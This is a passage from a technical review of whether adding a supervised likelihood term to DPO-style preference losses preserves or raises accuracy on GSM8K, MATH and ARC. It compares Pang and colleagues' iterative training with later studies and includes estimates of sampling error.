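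Because the model fails some problems in all 30 attempts, Pang and colleagues add the dataset's human-written solution to each problem's pool of correct solutions. If the model never solves a problem, this human solution is the chosen answer in all ten pairs. The pairs are therefore almost entirely on-policy, except on the hardest problems. Pang and colleagues drop problems without any wrong solution and examples that are too long, which leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They train for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or less than one and a half passes through the data. They choose the number of steps using 1,000 held-out training examples, then retrain for that many steps with those examples included.

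The other two tasks follow the same procedure with small changes. For MATH, the model wrote 20 solutions per problem, and each round used 15 pairs per problem, or about 75,000 pairs. ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, tested whether the method works outside mathematics. Its training set has no human-written reasoning, so the method could not use questions that the model never answered correctly. The first round on ARC had about 20,000 pairs.

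### Accuracy with and without the term

The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. All the trained models in it used data from the first round only.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO, from the chat model | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
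| DPO, from the SFT model | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO+NLL, from the chat model | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO+NLL, from the SFT model | 73.1 | not reported | not reported |

When training started from the chat model, accuracy was higher with the NLL term by 11.3 percentage points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Pang and colleagues give no error bars, but we can estimate them roughly from the sizes of the test sets (1,319, 5,000 and 1,172 questions). If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points on GSM8K, 0.7 on MATH and 1.5 on ARC. The gaps on GSM8K and MATH are therefore six to seven standard errors, far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. The gap on ARC is only slightly more than one standard error, so on its own it's weak evidence that the term helped there.

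On MATH, the harder benchmark, DPO+NLL scored 17.7 per cent and plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions scored 16.8, a difference of just over one standard error by the same calculation. The first round therefore shows clearly that adding supervision to DPO helped on MATH, but not that adding preference pairs to supervision did. On GSM8K both additions helped by a wide margin, as DPO+NLL also beat supervised fine-tuning by 7.9 points.

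### Preventing a drop or adding a gain?

DPO+NLL can beat plain DPO either because plain DPO made the model worse or because DPO+NLL made it better. Both happen in these results, depending on the starting model.

When training started from the chat model, plain DPO did no measurable harm to accuracy. It raised accuracy by 6.2 points on GSM8K and by 5.0 on ARC. On MATH, accuracy fell from 12.5 to 12.4 per cent. Pang and colleagues call this a degradation, but the difference is about five problems out of 5,000. In these runs, the NLL term's entire advantage came from raising accuracy further rather than preventing a loss.

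Plain DPO lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 65.2 to 60.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 16.8 to 10.5 per cent on MATH, which is lower than before any training. With the NLL term added, DPO raised the same model's GSM8K accuracy to 73.1 per cent. This is 12.8 points higher than with plain DPO, because the model avoided the 4.9-point drop and gained a further 7.9 points.

Only this run directly shows the term protecting accuracy that a model already had. Pang and colleagues report no matching run on MATH, where accuracy fell the most, so it is unknown whether the term would have prevented that drop.

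On ARC, plain DPO improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 79.8 to 83.5 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning had helped less on ARC than on GSM8K, possibly because ARC is multiple-choice. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so more of the chosen solutions will contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer. If the model learns less from imitating such solutions, there is less for DPO to undo. Pang and colleagues mention the noise from lucky guesses but don't use it to explain the difference between tasks.

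Plain DPO has raised accuracy in some newer models and lowered it in others. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports results for four models that had already had supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. On GSM8K, the effect of plain DPO ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 61.0 points, and Llama-3-8B-SFT fell from 78.5 to 62.3 per cent. But Lanchantin and colleagues trained a general instruction-tuned model on its own solutions, using a DPO loss with no supervised term, and its accuracy on their selection of MATH problems rose from 47.4 to 53.7 per cent.

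### Is the term just extra supervised training?

DPO+NLL includes supervised training on correct solutions, which plain DPO lacks. That training might explain the whole benefit, in which case a developer could get the same benefit more simply by fine-tuning first and then running DPO. The runs that started from the fine-tuned model test this. The table shows the earlier results as percentage-point changes from the untrained chat model.

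| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | +6.2 | −0.1 | +5.0 |
| SFT alone | +9.6 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Sum of the two rows above | +15.8 | +4.2 | +7.0 |
| SFT first, then DPO | +4.7 | −2.0 | +5.7 |
| DPO+NLL | +17.5 | +5.2 | +7.0 |

On all three tasks, the gain from DPO+NLL is close to the sum of the separate gains. Accuracy gains need not add up like this, so the close match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that the model can benefit from both kinds of training at once. Doing them in sequence worked much worse in mathematics, where fine-tuning followed by DPO gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning alone on both tests.

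So supervised training has to continue during preference training, as the likelihoods in the previous section suggested. Pang and colleagues conclude that a developer can skip the fine-tuning stage, because DPO+NLL reached 73.1 per cent on GSM8K with or without it.

The experiments do not test the reverse order, with DPO first and supervised fine-tuning second. If fine-tuning afterwards can restore the accuracy lost during DPO, a single combined loss would be convenient but not essential.

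### The likelihood curves

Pang and colleagues also tracked the average log-likelihood of the chosen and rejected solutions over 3,000 training steps, less than one pass through the GSM8K pairs. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely under DPO+NLL, from either starting model. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing in all four runs, but two of the models ended at 73.1 per cent accuracy and the others at 61.8 and 60.3, so a growing margin is a poor sign that accuracy is improving.

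On MATH and ARC, plain DPO barely increased the likelihood of the chosen solutions, while DPO+NLL increased it noticeably. Plain DPO clearly lowered the likelihood only on GSM8K, yet it still raised accuracy there when training started from the chat model. On MATH, the likelihood hardly changed under plain DPO and accuracy didn't improve. Within each task, the loss that produced the higher likelihood also produced the higher accuracy, but the size or direction of the likelihood change under plain DPO doesn't predict how accuracy changed across tasks.

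In two supervised runs on GSM8K, a large rise in the likelihood of the chosen solutions made little difference to accuracy. One model trained on the chosen solutions, which raised their likelihood a lot. The other trained on human-written solutions to the same problems, which barely changed the likelihood of the chosen ones. The first model scored 65.2 per cent and the second 63.5 per cent, a difference of about one standard error.

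Supervised training also makes the wrong solutions more likely, and Pang and colleagues suspect that this is why it falls short. They say only that the curves may help explain the accuracy results, and they are right to be cautious, because comparing whole losses can't isolate the effect of likelihood.

### Later rounds

Repeating the procedure raised accuracy further, by less each time.

| After DPO+NLL round | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
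|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |

The last gain on GSM8K is about seven problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance. Pang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the fixed set of training problems. A better model also makes fewer mistakes on these problems, so it produces fewer rejected solutions. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. The group raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds to get more wrong solutions, using 1.3 on GSM8K and ARC and 1.0 on MATH.

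They also checked whether the second round helped only because it added more pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round, using newly sampled solutions, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1 to 74.8 per cent. Two ordinary rounds with a similar total number of pairs reached 78.0 per cent. Most of the second round's gain therefore came from updating the model and sampling from it again.

However, the group reports no second round of plain DPO, so the relevant comparison for the effect of the NLL term is the first round, where the model reached 73.1 per cent with the term and 61.8 per cent without it. The final 81.6 per cent also reflects the repeated rounds and any interaction between them and the term, so comparing it with 61.8 per cent would overstate the term's effect. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that fresh solutions can help without a supervised term. Their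 DPO model reached 53.7 per cent on the MATH selection with solutions written once before training, and 58.9 per cent when the updated model took over writing them every 100 steps.

The final result was good by the standards of early 2024 for a model trained without additional problems. WizardMath and MetaMath had brought models of the same size and family to 81.6 and 82.3 per cent on GSM8K, but they used many extra training questions.

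### How reliable is the comparison?

The comparison with plain DPO was mostly fair. Both losses used the same first-round pairs, and Pang and colleagues searched the same values of every setting the two losses share, such as beta and the learning rate, so plain DPO did not do worse because of a carelessly chosen learning rate. DPO+NLL had one extra setting, alpha, which the group tuned in the first round, and this gave the group more chances to find a good configuration. That advantage might explain a point or two of the eleven-point gap, but hardly all of it.

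The researchers ran each experiment once, because training a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive, so they did not directly measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. On GSM8K, three first-round runs with the term, which differed in their starting model or amount of data, scored 73.1, 73.1 and 74.8 per cent, while the two without it scored 61.8 and 60.3. If chance variation were large enough to produce this gap, the scores within each group would probably be further apart. This check is not possible for MATH and ARC, which each have only one first-round run with the term. The researchers had also not released their code when the conference version appeared.

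Testing only one model is a bigger limitation. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* can't show whether the benefit depends on some property of Llama-2-70B-Chat, and *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) argues that it does. In that work, an NLL term lowered the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model after thorough supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, but raised it after only 100 steps of fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the term helps when the starting model is substantially underfitted, meaning it has not yet learned what supervised training could teach it. It explains the result of Pang and colleagues the same way, because they started from a general chat model without first fine-tuning it on mathematical data.

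That description fits Pang and colleagues' main run, but they also ran a control in which they fine-tuned on GSM8K solutions first. Accuracy was still 60.3 per cent without the term and 73.1 per cent with it. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that any prior fine-tuning on the task makes the term unnecessary.

But it doesn't fully refute the objection. The fine-tuned model was trained mainly on its own solutions and solved 65.2 per cent of the test problems. MetaMath reached 82.3 per cent, so supervised training with more varied data could take a model of this family much further. The fine-tuned Llama may therefore still have been underfitted in the relevant sense, and none of these experiments started from a model that was already strong at mathematics.

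Pang and colleagues also note that their recipe needs problems with known answers and a clear way to compare a response with the answer, and that they tested it on only three tasks. They say it is unclear whether the NLL term is necessary when the responses come from other models. In their own data, both responses in a pair were reasonably probable from the start, which may not be true of off-policy pairs.

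Either result is plausible in that case. The squeezing effect should be stronger on off-policy pairs, which would make it more useful to raise the probability of the chosen answer. But the NLL term would then also train the model to imitate solutions from another source, which may be better or worse than its own. In the slides for their conference talk, Pang and colleagues list as a next step finding out for which tasks and sampling methods plain DPO is harmful.

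## Do later tests on reasoning data confirm the benefit?

Later experiments on pairs of right and wrong solutions found much smaller gains from a supervised term than the 11 points that Pang and colleagues measured on GSM8K, and some found no gain. But some of these experiments also found that accuracy can collapse during training without the term.

### A half-billion-parameter model with no gain

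Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on UltraInteract, a public collection of reasoning problems with right and wrong solutions. The solutions are off-policy, meaning that the Qwen model did not generate them. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, then trained it with each loss for one pass over 220,000 examples, setting beta to 0.1, alpha to 1 and DPO-Positive's lambda to 5. They ran each configuration once and kept the better of two learning rates for each loss. They tested the model on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt.

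| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Problems solved, of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 362 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.91 | 355 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 383 |
| Bounded-DPO | 29.95 | 395 |

DPO+NLL solved seven fewer problems than plain DPO. At an accuracy of 28 per cent on 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Three of the six gaps in the table exceed one standard error, but none reaches two. In these three, Bounded-DPO leads DPO+NLL by 3.0 points and DPO by 2.5, and DPO-Positive leads DPO+NLL by 2.1. If all four models were equally accurate, the best and worst scores would still differ by three points or more about 30 per cent of the time.

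This calculation is somewhat too strict, because the four models answered the same problems and probably failed many of the same ones. If any two models had different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the gap between them would be 1.2 points. Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO+NLL would then exceed two standard errors, but the gap between DPO and DPO+NLL would still be less than half a standard error. Neither calculation includes variation between repeated training runs, though, because each configuration was trained only once.

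The experiment rules out a benefit from the NLL term as large as the one Pang and colleagues found, since even the stricter calculation puts the term's effect between a loss of about 4 points and a gain of about 3. That range also means the experiment does not show that the term does harm. DPO-Positive's lead of 1.6 points over DPO is compatible with a modest benefit or with none. Cho and colleagues give no GSM8K score for the model before preference training, so it's also unclear whether plain DPO had caused any loss of accuracy that a supervised term could have prevented.

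Bounded-DPO, which has no supervised term, scored highest. It beat DPO at every mixture weight Cho and colleagues tried, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem because they all use the same DPO model for comparison. One unlucky DPO run would make Bounded-DPO look better at every weight.

### ORPO and DPO on four kinds of mathematical data

Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, compared ORPO with DPO on solutions that the trained model had written itself. Before training, the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 76.1 per cent of GSM8K and 48.2 per cent of a 500-problem subset of MATH. It wrote five solutions to each training problem, and the group kept only problems on which two or three of the five were correct. They then used a separate reward model to select the highest-scoring correct solution as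 the chosen one and the highest-scoring wrong solution as the rejected one.

Their main interest was in how to obtain varied solutions, and they tried four ways:

- plain sampling at a high temperature;
- a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to think and reflect before it answers;
- Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out alternative continuations and keeps the most promising solutions;
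- their own method, Diversified-ThinkSolve, in which the model first lists five approaches to a problem and then writes one solution for each.

The group used only half of the larger chain-of-thought and tree-search sets, so each model trained on 1,097 to 1,586 pairs, a small fraction of what Pang and colleagues used. The group trained each model for five passes over the data, with ORPO's lambda fixed at 1. The table gives the best score for each combination.

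| Source of the solutions | GSM8K, ORPO | GSM8K, DPO | MATH, ORPO | MATH, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 77.6 | 77.6 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 77.4 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| Tree search | 79.0 | 77.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| Diversified-ThinkSolve | 77.2 | 81.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

ORPO leads on both tests with tree-search data, and DPO leads on both with Diversified-ThinkSolve data. The standard error of a difference is about 1.6 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on the MATH selection, so only DPO's four-point lead on GSM8K, at about two and a half standard errors, is large enough to interpret. That lead disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples, and the ORPO and DPO models trained on Diversified-ThinkSolve data both scored 85.8 per cent.

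How the scores were selected also favours DPO. Dokmeci and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and beta for DPO but only three learning rates for ORPO, and they chose the best setting and the best of five passes by accuracy on the test problems. Each cell therefore reports the highest of 40 scores for DPO but the highest of only 15 for ORPO. Scores on MATH often changed by several points from one pass to the next, so the highest of 40 will tend to be larger even if the two losses are equally good.

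Another reason for caution about the GSM8K figures is that all eight supervised fine-tuning runs, on four datasets and at two learning rates, have the same best score of 76.7 per cent. Agreement to a tenth of a point is unlikely to be chance, and Dokmeci and colleagues don't explain it.

### Collapse on tree-search data

The scores after each pass are more informative than the best scores. The table shows accuracy on the MATH selection for models trained on tree-search data. It includes SimPO, a preference loss that uses length-normalised likelihoods but no reference model or supervised term.

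| Training | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen solutions | 47.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| ORPO | 49.4 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 49.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| SimPO | 50.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

After the fifth pass, the ORPO model scored 13 points higher than the DPO model, a gap of about four standard errors. The DPO model had fallen more than ten points below the untrained model, and the SimPO model had lost nearly all its ability to solve these problems. The two methods that include supervision on the chosen solutions stayed within four points of their starting scores.

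Among results on correct and incorrect solutions since the experiments of Pang and colleagues, this one looks most like protection of existing accuracy, but it compares whole methods. Unlike DPO, ORPO has a supervised term, lacks a reference model, and divides by length. SimPO also lacks a reference model and divides by length, yet it collapsed even further than DPO, which suggests that the supervised term stabilises ORPO. However, SimPO's preference term also differs from ORPO's in form and scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised term.

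A developer who tests the model after each pass could stop DPO after the second, when its score is only 1.6 points below ORPO's best. On the other three datasets, DPO did not collapse on MATH. With Diversified-ThinkSolve data, the two losses without a supervised term did best on GSM8K, with SimPO reaching 83.2 per cent and DPO 81.2, against 77.2 for ORPO. In this study, ORPO kept the model close to its starting accuracy, which helped when the data were bad for the other losses but left ORPO behind when the data suited them.

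ORPO's supervised term did not protect the model from too high a learning rate. At 8 × 10⁻⁶, the rate that Dokmeci and colleagues took from the original ORPO work, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 45.6 per cent, about 30 points below the model's score before ORPO training. At a rate about eleven times lower, accuracy was 76.9 per cent. The group suggests that mathematics requires precision, which large parameter updates may disrupt. Their lambda, the weight on the preference term, may also have contributed, because they set it to 1, four to ten times the value in the main models of Hong and colleagues. Dokmeci and colleagues did not try a smaller value.

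### Tests with freshly written solutions

Two groups tested the NLL term itself in newer models that generated new solutions during training. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and school mathematics. For each problem, they paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one. They tried the term both when the latest version of the model generated the solutions for every training step and when the model generating them was updated only at intervals, and saw no benefit in either case.

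Their explanation is that the log-likelihood of the chosen solutions did not fall much in these runs, so the term had little to correct. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, which should be weaker with on-policy pairs.

Lanchantin and colleagues mention using a length-normalised NLL term, so its weakness on long solutions could be another reason. They note that such a term can also raise the probability of short responses more than that of long ones. This bias is unwelcome in their setting, where some runs without the term already drifted towards very short responses and lost accuracy.

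They don't report adding the term to their offline run, in which the original model wrote all the solutions before training began. That run is the one most like a single round of Pang and colleagues' training, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, did find a gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model generated eight solutions per problem, and a rule sorted them into correct and wrong by their final answers. Besides DPO on single pairs, they tested four losses that use all the correct and wrong solutions to a problem at once. They ran each loss with alpha at 0 and at 1, keeping beta at 5. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

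| Loss | Without the NLL term | With the NLL term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a single pair | 43.5 | 45.7 | +2.2 |
| DPO averaged over all pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 | +0.7 |
| Gap between the groups' average rewards | 46.6 | 47.6 | +1.0 |
| Multi-preference loss | 45.6 | 47.6 | +2.0 |
| Softmax over the wrong solutions | 44.1 | 47.3 | +3.2 |

No single row is convincing, because the average gives the 30 problems of a yearly AIME competition the same weight as 500 problems from MATH, and a few lucky answers can move it noticeably. On the MATH problems alone, the term raised DPO's accuracy from 83.0 to 85.4 per cent, about one standard error. The consistency across losses is better evidence. The average rose for all five, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the term had no effect. Across the 30 combinations of loss and test, 24 scores rose, five fell and one didn't change.

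Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone gave 43.1 per cent, slightly less than DPO alone. The combination did better than either, as it had for Pang and colleagues, but only by about two points. Using all pairs improved DPO by 2.4 points, about as much as the 2.2 points gained by adding the likelihood term to a single pair.

Leng and colleagues checked accuracy every five rounds of sampling and reported the best checkpoint on the same mathematics tests. This inflates all the scores somewhat. It also hides part of the likelihood term's effect, because several runs without the term improved at first and then collapsed, while those with it improved steadily. The table shows the collapsed runs at their peak, so it understates the gap they had at the end of training. The term would therefore matter more to a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps than to one who keeps the best checkpoint,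 who would see the small gains in the table.

Their alpha of 1 is stronger than it looks. They divide the log-likelihoods in the preference part by length as well, so for two solutions of equal length the ratio of upward to downward weight is

u / d = 1 + α / (β × σ(−margin))

With beta at 5, the ratio starts at 1.4 for solutions of any length. In Pang and colleagues' loss, which normalises only the NLL part, it starts at 1.2 for 100 tokens and 1.02 for 1,000. So the NLL term that helped a little in Qwen3 may have been much stronger relative to the preference part than the one that made no difference in Llama-3.1.

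### Larger effects with answers from other models

Leng and colleagues also trained on answers that 16 other models had written to general instructions. A reward model ranked the answers, and the top-ranked ones were used as chosen and the bottom-ranked ones as rejected, so the pairs are not strictly right and wrong solutions. The experiment is still relevant because it isolates the NLL term on off-policy data and includes the largest effects on mathematics in any of the later tests.

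The starting models were a Gemma model with four billion parameters and an Olmo model with seven billion, both already supervised fine-tuned. The table gives the average mathematics score at the end of training with beta set to 2, across four tests for Gemma and six for Olmo.

| Model and loss | Before training | Without the NLL term | With the NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, DPO | 19.5 | 10.8 | 21.5 |
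| Gemma-3-4B, gap between average rewards | 19.5 | 1.2 | 19.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, DPO | 32.0 | 42.8 | 46.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, gap between average rewards | 32.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 |

In Gemma, plain DPO almost halved the score, and the NLL term prevented this drop. In Olmo, plain DPO raised the score by 10.8 points, and the term added another 3.5. Without the term, the loss that compares groups of answers failed almost completely in both models. These results support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that the term is critical for stability with such losses.

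However, they report runs without the term only at a beta of 2, the lowest value they tried. With a low beta, the model has to move further from its reference copy to reach the same margin. They tested betas up to 15 with the term but report no matching runs without it, so it is unclear whether a higher beta alone would have prevented the collapse. The results show that the term can prevent collapse in an unstable configuration, but not that it is the only way to do so or that it would help as much in a stable one.

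### Reasoning about images

*Mixed Preference Optimization* also combines a preference loss with a supervised loss, but for models that read images as well as text. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), InternVL2-8B scored 79.2 per cent on M3CoT, a test of step-by-step reasoning about images, after training with the mixed loss. It scored 11.4 points lower after supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers.

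This large difference measures what the preference part adds to supervised training. To measure the effect of the supervised term, one would have to compare the mixed loss with the same loss without that term. The result is still consistent with the findings of Pang and colleagues, and with the Qwen3 runs, that imitating correct solutions is not enough on its own.

### Does any pattern survive?

The table orders the comparisons by the size of the effect. A positive number means the loss with a supervised term gave higher accuracy on mathematics. The first and last rows come from experiments in the previous section.

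| Experiment | Starting model | Who wrote the answers | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, NLL term | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Mostly the model itself | +11.3 on GSM8K, +5.3 on MATH |
| Leng and colleagues, NLL term | Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | Other models | +10.7 on average at the end of training |
| Leng and colleagues, NLL term | Olmo-3-7B, fine-tuned | Other models | +3.5 on average at the end of training |
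| Leng and colleagues, NLL term | Qwen3-4B-Base | The model itself, updated during training | +2.2 on average at the best checkpoint |
| Cho and colleagues, DPO-Positive | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | Other sources | +1.6 on GSM8K, within sampling error |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, NLL term | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model itself, updated during training | No benefit |
| Cho and colleagues, NLL term | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | Other sources | −0.5 on GSM8K, within sampling error |
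| Dokmeci and colleagues, ORPO instead of DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model itself | −4.0 to +1.2 on GSM8K, −1.8 to +1.6 on MATH, at the best pass |
| *Building Math Agents*, NLL term | Gemma 7B, thoroughly fine-tuned | Mainly the model itself | Negative |

Model strength does not explain the order. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained nothing from the NLL term, although it had the most room to improve. Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 83 per cent of the MATH selection after plain DPO, gained a little. The source of the answers does not explain the order either, since both on-policy and off-policy data appear near the top and bottom of the table.

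*Building Math Agents* proposed that the benefit depends on the amount of earlier supervised training, which explains the results somewhat better. A general chat model from 2023 and a base model without instruction tuning both gained, while a recent instruction-tuned model and two models already fine-tuned on reasoning solutions did not. This explanation fits the NLL results on right and wrong solutions, except for the control run of Pang and colleagues, in which the term helped a great deal even after fine-tuning on GSM8K. It fits the Gemma and Olmo runs less well, because both models had been through extensive supervised training.

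Those two models fit a different pattern, in which the term helps most when training without it is unstable. The fall in Gemma's score, the collapse of the group losses and DPO's decline on tree-search data all fit this pattern, as does the control run of Pang and colleagues, where plain DPO lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The results of Lanchantin and colleagues fit less clearly. Their DPO training often diverged suddenly, but they reduced this by changing an optimiser setting, and the NLL term brought no benefit. Another result from Pang and colleagues is a clearer exception. When training started from the chat model, plain DPO improved GSM8K accuracy by six points, and the term still added another eleven.

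Both patterns could hold, but they are after-the-fact explanations of a handful of experiments that differ in model, data, beta and the strength of the term. The stability pattern has stronger support because it appears in three separate studies and the drops in accuracy are far larger than sampling error. It suggests that the supervised term is useful more for preventing failed runs than for reliably adding accuracy, which is a smaller role than the first experiments suggested. The later tests on right and wrong solutions all used models of eight billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether the eleven-point gain in a 70-billion-parameter model depended on its size, its limited training in mathematics or something particular to those runs.

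## Do the terms protect mathematics when the training data are ordinary chat preferences?

Protecting mathematics with a supervised term is harder when the training data are general chat preferences. The term raises the likelihood of the chosen answers, which trains the model in mathematics if those answers are correct solutions. If they are chat replies, such as advice about a job interview, the term can protect mathematics only indirectly, by limiting how far the model drifts in general, and imitating those replies may itself cause some drift.

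### How a chat reply affects a mathematical solution

The earlier gradient formula extends to texts outside the training data. Let g_m be the gradient of the log-likelihood of some correct mathematical solution. After one small step on a chat pair,

change in the solution ∝ u × g_c·g_m − d × g_r·g_m

where u and d are again the weights on the chosen and rejected replies. An NLL term raises u. This helps the solution if making the chosen reply more likely also makes the solution more likely, and harms it if the two pull against each other.

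Suppose that d is 1, g_c·g_m is 1 and g_r·g_m is 2. Plain DPO changes the solution's log-likelihood by −1, and adding a supervised term that raises u to 3 makes the change +1. If g_c·g_m is instead −1 and g_r·g_m is 0, plain DPO again gives −1, but the same supervised term makes the change −3. When the chosen answers are themselves solutions, g_c·g_m is probably positive. For chat replies it could have either sign, and it will vary from one reply to the next.

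Who wrote the replies should also matter, because a model stays close to what it already does when it imitates its own replies but shifts towards a different style when it imitates another model's.

### GSM8K after training on UltraFeedback

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared nine preference losses on chat data and tested the models on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt. They used Mistral models with seven billion parameters and Llama-3 models with eight billion. For the "base" runs, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on chat conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public collection of general prompts with ranked answers from various models. For the "instruct" runs, they took the official chat models, had them write new answers to the same prompts, and used a reward model to rank the answers.

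Four of the losses, SLiC-HF, CPO, ORPO and RRHF, contain an NLL term. RRHF adds it to a hinge loss on length-normalised likelihoods. Among the other five, IPO replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error, and R-DPO corrects for the length of the answers. KTO scores each answer separately instead of comparing the two, and is a borderline case because part of its loss acts on the chosen answer alone.

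| Loss | NLL term | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 |
| CPO | yes | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 |
| RRHF | yes | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 |
| DPO | no | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 |
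| SimPO | no | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 |
| IPO | no | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 |
| KTO | no | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 |
| R-DPO | no | 18.12 | 37.00 | 39.27 | 43.90 |

In the Llama-3 runs from both starting points, every loss with an NLL term left the model more accurate than every loss without one. In the instruct runs, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points with the term and by 10 to 25 without it. The standard error of a difference between two scores is just under 2 points, so the choice of test questions can't explain a gap this large.

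The Mistral results are much less consistent. In the instruct runs, all nine losses left accuracy within about five points of the starting score and DPO barely reduced it, so a supervised term had little decline to prevent. In the base runs, RRHF reduced accuracy to 4.78 per cent, the worst score in the table, despite its supervised term. ORPO raised accuracy by 14 points and KTO by 10. These gains suggest that some kinds of further chat training brought out mathematical ability that the fine-tuned Mistral model already had but its starting score didn't reflect, which is a different effect from protecting accuracy.

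Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's good results to its supervised loss, and later state that objectives with such a loss maintain mathematical performance. RRHF also has a supervised loss, but it is a counterexample in more than one experiment. When the group re-ranked the Llama-3 answers with a stronger reward model and repeated the training, RRHF lost 10 points on GSM8K, while KTO lost only 2.3.

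Besides the supervised term, the losses also differ in their preference part, in whether they use a reference model and in their learning rates, which Meng and colleagues searched separately for each loss. In the Llama-3 runs, the losses with an NLL term also improved chat win rates less than the others, so they may have preserved accuracy on mathematics only because they changed the model less.

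Whatever drift occurred affected mathematics far more than factual knowledge. DPO lowered the Llama-3 instruct model's score by 19 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. One plausible reason is that errors compound over a multi-step solution. A model that gets each step right 93 per cent of the time solves about 70 per cent of five-step problems, but at 87 per cent per step it solves only about 50 per cent. A modest loss of reliability at each step could therefore produce a fall as large as the one on GSM8K.

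### SimPO with and without a supervised loss

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues added an NLL term to SimPO and trained the Llama-3 instruct model on the re-ranked answers. This is much closer to a clean test, because the model, the data and the preference loss are the same with and without the term. They don't report the term's weight.

| Llama-3 instruct | GSM8K | ARC | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
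| Before preference training | 68.69 | 61.01 | 51.66 | 67.06 |
| SimPO | 55.65 | 66.64 | 63.86 | 66.51 |
| SimPO with an NLL term | 64.06 | 63.82 | 60.52 | 66.74 |

SimPO alone lowered the model's GSM8K score by 13.0 points. Adding the NLL term reduced that loss to 4.6 points, an improvement of 8.4 points, or about 111 of the 1,319 problems. The improvement is more than four standard errors and the remaining loss is about two and a half standard errors, so the term prevented much of the loss but probably not all of it.

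SimPO alone improved the model on ARC and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and adding the NLL term reduced both gains. On all four tests, the model trained with the term scored between the starting model and the one trained with SimPO alone. We would expect this if the term limited how much SimPO changed the model in general. But the effect was uneven, since the term removed about two thirds of the drop on GSM8K and only about a quarter of the gain on TruthfulQA.

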